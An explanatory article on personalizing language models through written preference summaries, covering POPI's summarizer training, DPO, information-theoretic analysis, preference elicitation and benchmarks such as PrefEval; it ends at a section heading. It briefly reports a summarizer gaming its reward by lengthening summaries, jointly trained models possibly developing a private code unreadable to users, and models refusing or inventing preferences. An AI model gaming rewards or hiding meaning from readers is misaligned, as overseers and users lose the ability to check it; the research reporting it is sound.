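# Personalizing language models with written preference summaries: learning from what users say, choose and correct

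## How a written summary of preferences personalizes a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them further on people's judgments of their answers, aiming for answers that people generally like. A style that most people rate highly can still be wrong for a user who wants a worked example first, no preamble, or the technical term instead of the everyday one. Personalization means adapting the model's answers to an individual user.

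One way to personalize a language model is to write a short description of the user's preferences, called a preference summary, and include it in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers). The summary is based on the user's signals, which are what the user has said, chosen, rated or corrected. Sometimes the user writes the summary, but in research a language model, called the summarizer, usually writes it. The model that answers the user's requests is called the generator. The same model can do both jobs, or the two models can come from different companies.

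### Two steps, and one user taken through them

Methods of personalization differ a good deal in their machinery, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, reduce them to two steps:

z = f(s)

y = g(x, z)

The inference function f turns the user's signals s into a representation z of their preferences. The generation function g then produces the response y from the request x and z. Since f doesn't depend on the request, a system can compute z once per user and reuse it for every later request. However, g receives no information about the signals except through z, so it can't use anything f leaves out. Chen and colleagues add the condition that preferences stay fairly stable from one request to the next. This condition holds less well for someone who writes formally to a superior and casually to a sister.

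Take an invented user, Irena, who owns a bakery. She once typed that she is no accountant. Between two explanations of sales tax she picked the one that went through a till receipt, and later she picked an explanation of loan interest that began with an actual loan. When the assistant drafted a letter to her flour supplier, she struck out the opening pleasantries and cut the rest by half. This statement, these two choices and this correction make up s. From them a summarizer might write the following z:

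> The user owns a bakery and has no accounting background. They prefer a concrete example with amounts before the general rule. They want short text without opening pleasantries, and they dislike financial terms.

The summary's last sentence is a guess and may be wrong. Irena never objected to a financial term; the summarizer inferred the dislike from her remark about accountants. Because the summary is text, she can find and delete that sentence.

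Irena now asks what depreciation is. The system builds this prompt:

> Preferences of this user: (the four sentences above)
>
> Answer the request below in a way that suits this user.
>
> Request: What is depreciation?

Given the request alone, the generator might answer that depreciation is the systematic allocation of a tangible asset's cost over its useful life, and then describe the straight-line and declining-balance methods. Given the whole prompt, it might answer, "Say you buy an oven for €6,000 and expect it to last ten years. You count €600 of the price as a cost each year, and that yearly cost is depreciation." Only the prompt differs between the two cases; the generator's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are the same.

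The summary can go in the system prompt, which is text that an assistant's operator places before the conversation and that applies to every answer. In *PRISM-X*, an experiment with 530 people, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a profile written by GPT-4o in the system prompt, next to demographic details such as age and employment status. Chen and colleagues instead put the summary in the message that carries the request, and their system prompt contains only a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.

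The paper also includes summaries for science explanations at five levels of education. The one for a user whose hidden profile is a child in elementary school contains the words "child-centric language and simple definitions", and the generator, asked how a thermostat works, compares it to a seesaw. The summary for an expert contains "technical accuracy and technical jargon", and the answer covers bimetallic strips and thermistors. The summary for a preteen contains the phrase "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy", and in the answer that follows, the thermostat wrongly turns the heating on when the room is too hot. The whole summary goes into the prompt, so a bad line can affect the answer, but one example can't show that this phrase caused the error, since the generator was a small model and might have made it anyway.

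### Where the evidence comes from and how a system stores it

Personalizing a language model with a written preference summary involves choosing what evidence to use and, separately, what form to keep the result in. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes settings pages and custom instructions as invitations to state one's preferences, typically in broad terms such as accurate, concise or creative. A written summary can also draw on other evidence, so its quality need not be limited by how well people know themselves.

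*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that learns preferences from users' corrections. A language model compares the assistant's draft with the user's edited version and writes down a preference that would explain the edits. The system then adds that description to later prompts. Users never have to say what they want, and Gao and colleagues suspect that many could not say it fully. POPI's summarizer also produces text without needing a self-description from the user. It works mostly from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with the preferred one marked.

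The same choices can instead be used to learn a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user inside one particular model. In P-DPO, the method that Kirk and colleagues tested, the embedding fills ten token positions in front of the prompt (a token is a word or part of one). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes LoRe as learning a set of directions along which responses can be better or worse, sharing them among all users, and keeping one weight per direction for each user. Nobody can read such a list as text, and Chen and colleagues point out that moving it to a different generator typically takes more training, whereas any language model accepts a paragraph of English.

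A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model for each user, training it further so that its weights encode the user's preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning as a heavyweight intervention. Gao and colleagues object that it is expensive and that the fine-tuned copies may lose the safety guarantees developers established by testing the original model before release.

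| Method | Evidence | Form of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Statements by the user | Text in the user's own words |
| CIPHER | Corrections to drafts | Text by a language model |
| POPI | Mainly preference pairs | Text by a trained summarizer |
| User embeddings (P-DPO, LoRe) | Ratings or choices | Learned numbers, tied to one model |
| Fine-tuning per user | Usually choices | Changed weights |

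The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems may store an explicitly stated preference as text, a reward vector or an embedding. A system can also combine these forms. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains text profiles that an embedding model can then convert into numbers.

Doubts about whether users know their own preferences apply to custom instructions, which users write themselves, but not to written summaries in general. The weak point of CIPHER and POPI is that the summarizer may misinterpret the evidence, because an edit or a choice usually has several possible explanations and the summary gives only one.

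### From recommender profiles to prompts

This problem arose earlier in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. These systems commonly represent a user as an embedding. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the embedding with a written summary short and clear enough for the user to check and edit. The proposal already had two steps, writing the summary and then making recommendations from it alone. The summary could come from the user's behaviour, from ratings, or directly from the user.

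Radlinski and colleagues give the example of a viewer who disliked *The Hangover*. The system summarizes this as a dislike of romantic comedies. The viewer edits the summary to explain that they dislike drunken antics but welcome more refined romantic comedies, and *Roman Holiday* then appears among the recommendations. Letting people edit the summary helps because a single thumbs-down could not have distinguished between the two explanations. But it works only if people read the summary, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer one can hold more information but takes more effort to check.

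Later work built such recommenders. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) used profiles that a language model wrote from users' reviews. The average rating in both datasets was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of the profiles listed only likes. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies now find text-profile recommenders about as accurate as existing systems, or sometimes more accurate, though the main purpose is still to let users see and check their profiles.

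Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, added a summary of the user to a language model's prompt. Earlier systems searched a user's past texts for the few most relevant to the request and pasted those in. Richardson and colleagues had a language model summarize the user's data in advance. They tested this on LaMP, a collection of tasks in which a model must predict something that a particular person wrote or did. When the task was to identify which of two papers a researcher had cited, accuracy was 0.709 with four retrieved items and 0.738 with a summary by GPT-3.5 and no retrieved items. When the task was to write headlines as a given journalist would, four retrieved examples scored slightly higher than a summary plus one example (0.188 against 0.181 on a measure of word overlap). Perhaps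 a summary captures research interests better than headline style, though the gap on headlines is small.

LaMP's tasks are still used, for example in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), which again has a model write profiles from users' histories. But the tasks measure something related to preference rather than preference itself, since someone who writes clumsy headlines may well want an assistant that writes better ones.

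### Learning from preference pairs

Richardson and colleagues gave their summarizers an instruction and no further training. Training a summarizer or a generator requires a measure of success, and preference pairs supply one. The Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank sports teams from match results, assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

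P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The older way to use this is to fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. Suppose a model π maximizes reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this training. Then its probabilities reveal the rewards: r(x, y) equals β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts the two rewards. What remains is a loss for each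 pair, which training pushes down:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

In words, training should raise the probability of the preferred response by more than that of the rejected one, relative to where each started. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. At the start, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the update.

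This formula has no term for the user, so if one person marks the long answer as preferred and another marks the short one, their pairs push the same weights in opposite directions. One way to personalize it is to train a separate π for every person, which Chen and colleagues dismiss as infeasible. P-DPO instead adds the user's embedding to the input. It also trains on each pair with a generic embedding, which the model can use for new users. POPI adds the written summary z and trains the summarizer on the same loss.

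### Judges, simulated users and the pooled baseline

The usual score for the finished system is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its response to another system's. The judge can be a person but is often a language model. In POPI's tests, GPT-4o receives the request, two answers in random order, and a written description of the user that the personalized system never had, and it picks the answer that fits the description better. Real users don't come with such a description, and without one, model judges can be poor at distinguishing the responses people prefer from those they reject. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model responses, a model judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differ by only about 5 points, while the participants' own ratings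 differ by about 28. The judge's 5-point difference is small, although some of the contrast with the participants' ratings is expected because they chose with those ratings in view.

A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a person with given preferences. It can converse, choose and edit as well as judge. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and had it correct the assistant's drafts to match. They had to make it check first whether a draft already met the preference, because otherwise it edited every draft, including those that needed no changes. Kirk and colleagues ran one experiment twice, once with people and once with GPT-4o in their place. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models but did poorly on individual judgments.

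A win rate also depends on which model the system is compared with. A pooled baseline is trained on many users' preferences, with no information about the individual. Kirk and colleagues made theirs by running ordinary DPO on all the PRISM participants' choices. A personalized system can beat an untrained model by learning only what nearly everyone likes, but it must learn something about the individual to beat the pooled model. Kirk and colleagues note that even the pooled model can adapt a little, because people who ask similar things may share tastes.

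Chen and colleagues compare POPI with the generator given no user information, but not with a model trained on all users' pooled preferences. Their results therefore don't show how much of any improvement comes from personalization rather than from preferences most users share. For example, their summaries for a college student and for an expert both specify proper grammar and sentence structure, which would suit most readers.

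## What makes one summary better than another: the formal analysis

To train a summarizer, a developer needs a score that favours lines specific to the user over lines that would suit almost anyone. Chen and colleagues build such a score from preference pairs. In POPI, a summary scores well if adding it to the prompt shifts the generator's probabilities towards the responses the user preferred.

### From one model per user to one summary per user

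Chen and colleagues start by supposing that each user i has a separate generator π_i, trained only on that user's pairs. They consider this ideal but infeasible. The loss for one pair would be the ordinary DPO loss with π_i in place of π.

They then replace all these generators with a single shared one, π, which receives the user's summary z_i along with the request:

ℓ_i = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x, z_i) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x, z_i) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

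The full loss, L, is the average of ℓ_i over users, their pairs, and the summaries the summarizer might write for them.

The reference model in the denominators never receives the summary. When training starts, the generator and the reference are the same model, so each ratio compares the probability of a response with and without the summary in the prompt. A blank summary leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the loss is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose Irena's summary raises the log-probability of the explanation with the oven by 15 and lowers that of the textbook definition by 5. With β = 0.01, the value that worked best for Chen and colleagues, the loss falls to 0.598. In this step, the generator only assigns probabilities to two existing responses, so the loss measures how well the summary helps to separate good answers from bad ones, and only indirectly how good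 an answer the generator would write itself.

### Training through sampled text

Developers normally train a model by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. This works for the generator, whose probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but not for the summarizer, because its output reaches the generator as words. A slight change in the summarizer's weights might raise the probability of writing "short" instead of "brief" from 0.50 to 0.51, but the words in a summary already sampled don't change, so its loss stays the same and there is no gradient for training the summarizer.

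Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by using only the score of a summary and the probability that the summarizer gave it. If R(z) is the score and π_φ the summarizer, then:

gradient of the average score = average of R(z) · ∇ log π_φ(z|s)

Each update makes high-scoring summaries more probable, without having to pass gradients back through the words. Updates based on raw scores are noisy, since a summary can score well merely because the pair was easy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who train summaries of LinkedIn members with a similar method in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the usual remedy is to compare each score with a baseline. An older algorithm trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which POPI also uses, drops the critic and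 compares each summary with others written for the same user.

At each step of POPI's training, the system draws a user and one of that user's pairs, and the summarizer writes several candidate summaries from the user's signals. Each candidate's reward is its negative loss, −ℓ_i. If four candidates have losses of 0.60, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72, the mean is 0.67. The first candidate is 0.07 better than average and becomes more probable, while the last is 0.05 worse and becomes less probable. GRPO also caps how much a single batch can change the model. The summarizer never receives the request in the scoring pair, so it can't tailor a summary to that pair, and over many steps training favors wording that helps across requests.

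The reward applies to the summary as a whole. If the best of four summaries for Irena contains the doubtful sentence about financial terms, that sentence becomes more probable along with the good ones. Only further comparisons with similar summaries that lack the sentence can correct this.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty for drifting away from the summarizer as it was before training:

L + α · KL( π_φ(·|s) ‖ π_φref(·|s) )

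KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and increases as they differ more. The original summarizer writes ordinary English, so the penalty discourages strings of words that steer the generator correctly but mean nothing to a reader, though it does little to discourage fluent sentences that are false.

According to Chen and colleagues, the penalty also makes summaries shorter, without any explicit limit on length. But when they tested different weights, length did not fall steadily as the weight rose. Summaries averaged 198 tokens at half the chosen weight, 53 at the chosen weight and 132 at two and a half times that weight. Arora and colleagues, whose reward comes from predicting job applications, stopped their run early because the summaries were growing so fast. They call this growth reward hacking, since a longer text has more chances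 to include something that raises the score. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed the growth, and an explicit length penalty held the summaries at about 150 tokens.

### Why the summarizer comes first

POPI first trains the summarizer with the generator's weights frozen. An optional second stage freezes the summarizer and trains the generator by backpropagation on the same loss. Training both together could produce a private code in which "banana", for example, might stand for technical detail. The loss would fall, but the summary would be meaningless to the user and useless to any other generator. A frozen generator already responds to English words in roughly their usual sense, so the summarizer has to use them that way.

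Chen and colleagues tested alternating between the two stages for several rounds, using a one-billion-parameter model and ELIX, a public dataset of science explanations. The summaries grew from 223 tokens to an average of 2,047.95, which suggests that nearly all of them reached the 2,048-token limit. They worked about as well as two-stage summaries when paired with the generator trained during those rounds. But with the original generator, answers based on them won only 17% of comparisons against answers written with no summary, while answers based on two-stage summaries won 53%.

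A private code could explain this, but the small model may instead handle long prompts badly. In a separate test, it won only 19% of comparisons when given summaries of about 540 tokens from an untrained summarizer, which had no chance to develop a code with another model. Either way, the two-stage summaries transferred much better to another generator.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the generator also has a drawback, since the summarizer may drop details that the frozen generator can't use but a retrained one could. They suspect this is one reason why, on a dataset of forum discussions, a retrained generator was mostly more accurate with the raw signals than with POPI's summaries.

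### Splitting the loss into its parts

Call the two responses in a pair A and B, in random order, and let c be the user's choice. To keep the notation short, x now stands for the request together with both responses. Through the Bradley–Terry formula, the generator's probabilities imply a probability Q(c|x, z) for each choice, and the loss for a pair is −log Q(c|x, z). Now let P(c|x, z) be the true frequency: among all users with summary z, the share who would make choice c. Adding and subtracting log P gives:

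−log Q(c|x, z) = log[ P(c|x, z) / Q(c|x, z) ] − log P(c|x, z)

Averaged over users and pairs, the first term on the right is the divergence between the true frequencies and the generator's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the generator draws exactly the right conclusion from each summary. The second term averages to the entropy H(c|x, z), the uncertainty about the choice that remains once the summary is available. Mutual information is the amount by which the summary reduces that uncertainty:

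I(c; z|x) = H(c|x) − H(c|x, z)

Substituting this into the average gives the decomposition that Chen and colleagues derive:

L = generator error + H(c|x) − I(c; z|x)

The middle term depends only on the users, so training can't change it. Training can lower the loss by making summaries more informative about the choice or by reducing the generator's error.

The decomposition also shows how a generic line can earn a reward. An instruction to use proper grammar that appears in every user's summary contains no information about any individual. But in the first stage, a frozen generator with a blank summary gives each response in a pair a probability of one half, even when 90% of people prefer the same one. The loss for such a pair is 0.693, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.368 is generator error. An instruction that reflects the majority's taste can remove much of this error without personalizing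 anything. A developer could check for this by giving each user someone else's summary, because any improvement that remains doesn't depend on the individual.

### An example with two types of user

Suppose half of all users prefer a simple answer to a technical one with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. With no summary, the best prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the summary always gives the user's correct type, the best prediction is 0.9 for the answer that type usually prefers, and the loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. Some loss remains because users sometimes choose against their type.

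Now suppose the summary names the right type 80% of the time. When it says that a user likes simple answers, the user picks the simple one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The loss is 0.573, so this summary supplies only about a third of the information in a perfect one (0.120 nats out of 0.368).

Even this figure assumes that the generator accounts for errors in the summary. If it treats the summary as correct and predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.677, hardly better than with no summary. If the summary were right only 75% of the time, the same prediction would give a loss of 0.765, which is worse than with no summary. So "probably prefers simple answers" may be a better line than "prefers simple answers", provided that the generator responds to the difference.

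| Summary | Predicted probability of the choice that fits it | Information | Generator error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Right 80% of the time, generator allows for mistakes | 0.74 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.573 |
| Right 80% of the time, taken at face value | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.677 |
| Always wrong, taken at face value | 0.90 | 0.368 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

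The summary in the last row always names the wrong type, but it has as much information as one that is always right, since anyone who knew the pattern could reverse it. A generator trained alongside such summaries could learn to reverse them and reach a loss of 0.325. A frozen generator uses the ordinary meaning of "simple", and the resulting loss of 2.083 would quickly push the summarizer away from the false description.

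### Can a summary be more useful than the history behind it?

The summarizer works only from the user's signals s, so its summary can't hold more information about the user's choices than those signals do:

I(c; z|x) ≤ I(c; s|x)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add to the information it holds about something else. Suppose the only evidence about a user in the example is one earlier choice between a simple and a technical answer, and that such a choice matches the user's type 90% of the time. The lowest average loss any summary of that evidence can reach is then 0.471. With three earlier choices, the limit is 0.366. A good summarizer may use general patterns, such as that people who say they are no accountant tend to dislike jargon. These patterns help it interpret the evidence about Irena, but they don't add new evidence about her.

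By this argument, pasting the whole history into the prompt could never be worse than summarizing it, at least for a generator with unlimited powers of inference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

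I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest any can reach when given nothing. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing the data first can raise the result, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this effect more cautiously, as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

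A small language model given a few pairs of long science explanations may fail to work out what the preferred ones have in common. A summarizer trained for the purpose can work this out once and state the result in a sentence. This would explain why POPI's short summaries usually did better than roughly 3,000 tokens of raw pairs when the generator stayed frozen. It also fits the forum results, because retraining lets the generator do more with raw signals, so processing them beforehand helps less.

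Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative, but they require that the family V always include the option of ignoring the input. The result doesn't carry over to a frozen generator, which is a single predictor and may have no such option, so a poor summary can make its answers worse than no summary would. Even a model that benefits on average can do worse on individual examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the measure for a single example can be negative, which means that the model would have done better on that example without the input.

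### Predicting choices and describing the user

POPI's reward depends on predicting choices, and there is some reason to expect this to favour true descriptions. For a user whose hidden profile was a child in elementary school, the untrained summarizer wrote that the preferred responses used "formal and structured language". After training, it wrote that they were informal and used simple definitions. The first description was nearly the opposite of the truth and would have steered a frozen generator towards the responses this user rejected.

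A preference pair records only which response the user preferred, not why. *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, by Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, makes this point and uses a model to infer what sort of person might prefer each response. When Irena chose the explanation with the till receipt, she may have liked the concrete amounts, or she may have liked that it was shorter. If the concrete response is also the shorter one in most pairs, "prefers concrete examples" and "prefers short answers" predict her choices about equally well and earn about the same reward, even though Irena could have said at once which was right. The two summaries predict different choices once she asks for something where a good example takes a page.

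Some summaries may predict preferences well because of how researchers made the data. The summary for the preteen, which mentions a possible lack of technical accuracy, may be an example. If the responses written for that age group tended to be less accurate, this phrase would help identify the preferred response, but few users would want their assistant to follow it as an instruction.

The reward also does not depend on whether a user would be willing to have the information written down. Chen and colleagues report that the summaries they inspected were mostly about style and topics, but add that nothing in the objective enforces this and that the signals can include demographic attributes. If a person's age helps to predict their choices, training will favour mentioning it. A summary earns no reward for including a true and important preference if no pair in the training data depends on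 it.

A developer can fix some of these problems by adding terms to the reward. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) applies the same two-step design to students, with one model summarizing what a student knows and a second predicting the student's answers from that summary. The reward combines the accuracy of those predictions with a penalty for length and optional structural requirements, such as a section on misconceptions. A similar rule could require a preference summary to mark its guesses as guesses. Such a rule would ensure that the required content is present, but not that it is correct.

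### Choosing questions by expected information

In POPI the summarizer has to work with whatever signals the user has already left. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, instead choose which signals to collect. Their method, OPEN, recommends news articles. It represents a user by a list of weights θ, one for each feature of an article, such as whether it discusses science. If φ(a) lists the features of article a, the probability that the user prefers a to b is:

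P(a preferred to b) = σ( θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward for an article equal to the sum of the weights of its features. OPEN starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and narrows it with each answer. The best question q is the one whose answer y should reduce the uncertainty most. Since the answer isn't available in advance, OPEN averages over the answers it expects:

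EIG(q) = average over y of [ H(θ) − H(θ|y, q) ]

This expected information gain equals the mutual information between the user's weights and the user's answer to the question. In the example with two types, asking a new user to choose between a simple and a technical answer has an expected gain of 0.368 nats. A perfect summary supplies the same amount of information about that choice, because mutual information is symmetric. If the two types would choose a given option with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected gain is only 0.020 nats, and if all users would choose the same option, it is zero.

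OPEN uses GPT-4 to list ten features of news articles and rank them by likely importance, and OPEN assumes that users vary more on the features near the top. Each question offers two options with two features each, so there are 990 possible questions. OPEN picks the one with the largest expected gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words and invents an article to illustrate each option. Calculating the new distribution exactly is intractable, so OPEN keeps a sample of possible weight lists, favors those that predicted the user's answer, and draws a new sample around them.

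Handa and colleagues tested this with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices between pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's questions led to better predictions sooner than comparisons that GPT-4 devised on its own. The predictions were much worse when participants saw OPEN's questions as lists of features without GPT-4's wording. OPEN's weights also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same questions and answers. A summarizer has to make a similar inference from a user's record. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and wasn't trained for this task, so the result may not hold for newer or specially trained models.

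OPEN and POPI use mutual information differently. A question in OPEN is good if it reveals the weights, whether or not later choices depend on them, while a POPI summary is better only if it helps predict choices. OPEN tracks the uncertainty in each weight, which a written summary conveys only if it is carefully worded. However, OPEN can't learn about preferences outside its ten features. If a reader cared mainly about article length, which is not one of those features, their answers would steadily reduce OPEN's uncertainty about weights that hardly matter to them.

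Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted participants' choices less well than the learned weights did, and the researchers conclude that self-reported rankings are a poor guide to actual preferences. The comparison is unfair to self-reports, because OPEN's own ranking, without the weights behind it, also predicted choices less well than the weights did. At least part of the gap therefore comes from reducing preferences to an order. A written summary can lose the same information. Irena's lists a concrete example and a short text as things she wants, but not how much each matters to her, so the generator has no basis for choosing between them when a good example would make the text long.

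## Benchmark tests of whether models follow preferences stated in conversation

A model normally receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including any preference the user has already typed. If that is enough for the model to follow the preference, the user may need neither a summarizer nor well-chosen questions. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether it is enough. They write a preference, place it in a conversation, add unrelated talk, and finish with a request that the preference ought to affect.

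### PrefEval: one preference at a growing distance

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs each of 1,000 user preferences with a request where an ordinary answer would probably be wrong for that user. One user refuses to use ride-sharing services and asks for the best way to get around Chicago. Another has a phobia of birds and asks for a good pet for an apartment. Most of the preferences concern what the model should recommend, whereas a summary like Irena's concerns how it should write.

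Each preference comes in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. In the choice form, the user asks for suggestions and reveals the preference by picking one from the assistant's list. For example, someone who dislikes pixel art picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* over three games drawn in that style. In the third form, the user reveals the preference in a single passing remark during a longer dialogue about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a trip to a bookstore mentions wanting a café with gluten-free snacks.

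Zhao and colleagues put the preference at the start and then inserted up to 300 turns of other people's chats, about 100,000 tokens, before the request. They compared five methods:

- No help: the model simply answers the request.
- Reminder: a sentence after the request asks the model to take the earlier discussion and the user's preference into account.
- Self-critique: the model answers, checks its answer against the user's preferences, and rewrites it.
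- Worked examples: the prompt includes five examples of reasoning from a preference to a suitable answer (few-shot chain of thought).
- Retrieval: a search model finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the request and copies them into the prompt.

Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer followed the preference and was helpful. People who checked samples of its verdicts agreed with 92% to 97% of them, depending on the form. The table shows the percentage of Claude 3 Sonnet's own answers that followed the preference after 10, 70 and 300 turns of unrelated conversation.

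| Method | One sentence | Choice among options | Remark in a longer dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 13 / 8 / 8 | 7 / 6 / 6 | 7 / 6 / 7 |
| Reminder | 99 / 87 / 55 | 91 / 77 / 55 | 93 / 66 / 56 |
| Self-critique | 93 / 63 / 22 | 43 / 14 / 10 | 47 / 18 / 15 |
| Worked examples | 79 / 34 / 26 | 56 / 24 / 23 | 44 / 23 / 24 |
| Retrieval | 92 / 78 / 70 | 91 / 80 / 66 | 80 / 65 / 66 |

With the reminder, which doesn't repeat the preference, the model found and applied nearly every explicit preference at ten turns, but without help it did so only about one time in seven. At 300 turns the reminder worked only about half the time, and retrieval, which copies passages likely to be relevant next to the request, did better. Self-critique worked well for explicit preferences at a short distance but much less well for the other two forms of preference. The added prompting also caused new errors,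 since models sometimes invented a preference or refused to answer because they couldn't find one.

Averaged over topics, the six main models followed 10% to 17% of explicit preferences and 6% to 11% of implicit ones at ten turns without help. The paper's headline figure, below 10% for most models, fits the results for implicit preferences better than those for explicit ones. In a smaller test on restaurant requests, GPT-4o followed 7% of preferences at ten turns without help and 98% with the reminder, but only 23% with the reminder at 300 turns. The model o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, reached 98% with the reminder at both ten and 300 turns. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

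The scores are also low partly because of how Zhao and colleagues chose the items. They generated about 10,000 pairs of preferences and requests, had five models answer without seeing the preference, and favoured the pairs where the answers most often went against it. A model that ignores the stated preference will therefore fail almost every item. For many requests, an answer given without knowing the user's preferences wouldn't conflict with them, so the 13% in the table isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users get suitable answers.

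Training can make models use preferences without a reminder. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers it had written with the reminder in place, and then removed the reminder. On topics outside the training data, it followed explicit preferences more often than the same model did with retrieval. For restaurant requests, its accuracy rose from 2% to 55% when users had revealed the preference in a passing remark, but only from 4% to 14% when they had revealed it through a choice. Training on explicit statements seems to have helped less with choices because the model has to infer the preference, whereas a remark puts it into words.

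### Remembering a preference without using it

A bad answer in PrefEval could mean that the model couldn't recall the preference or that it could but didn't use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) separates the two by testing each preference twice. The Know test is a direct question, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The Act test, in a separate session, is a request that doesn't mention allergies, for example for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic.

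The researchers used 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users, each with a history of roughly 30,000 tokens. They expressed every preference in three ways. For example, a user might say outright that pollen gives them hay fever, ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests a tea house instead of the park, or describe watery eyes on windy days with blossom and ask for tablets that won't make them sleepy.

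When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99% of them but acted on only 38%. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled more than 99% and acted on 72%. Recall fell sharply when the preference was a detail in some other task. GPT-4o recalled 37% of those preferences, and 61% of the ones it had to infer from a conversation about related matters. On average across these three kinds of expression, even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, used only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

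Feng and colleagues also tested systems that process the history before the request arrives. Mem0, which extracts and stores short factual statements from each session, is the closest of these to a preference summary. When GPT-4o-mini generated the responses, it used 55% of the preferences it recalled with Mem0, up from 16% without it. This suggests that a short statement is easier to act on than the conversation it came from. But preprocessing can lose information. Zep, which turns conversations into a graph of linked facts, recalled only 53% of the explicit preferences, while GPT-4o-mini recalled 84% when it read the full history.

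The Act test may understate how often models give suitable answers. To pass, an answer must take the preference into account more than the same model's answer without memory does. If the picnic answer without memory already warns about pollen, an equally careful answer from a model that remembers the allergy may fail. This could partly explain why preferences about health and therapy had the lowest rates of use, since models often add health warnings for everyone. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 99% and 38%.

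### Preferences spread over many sessions

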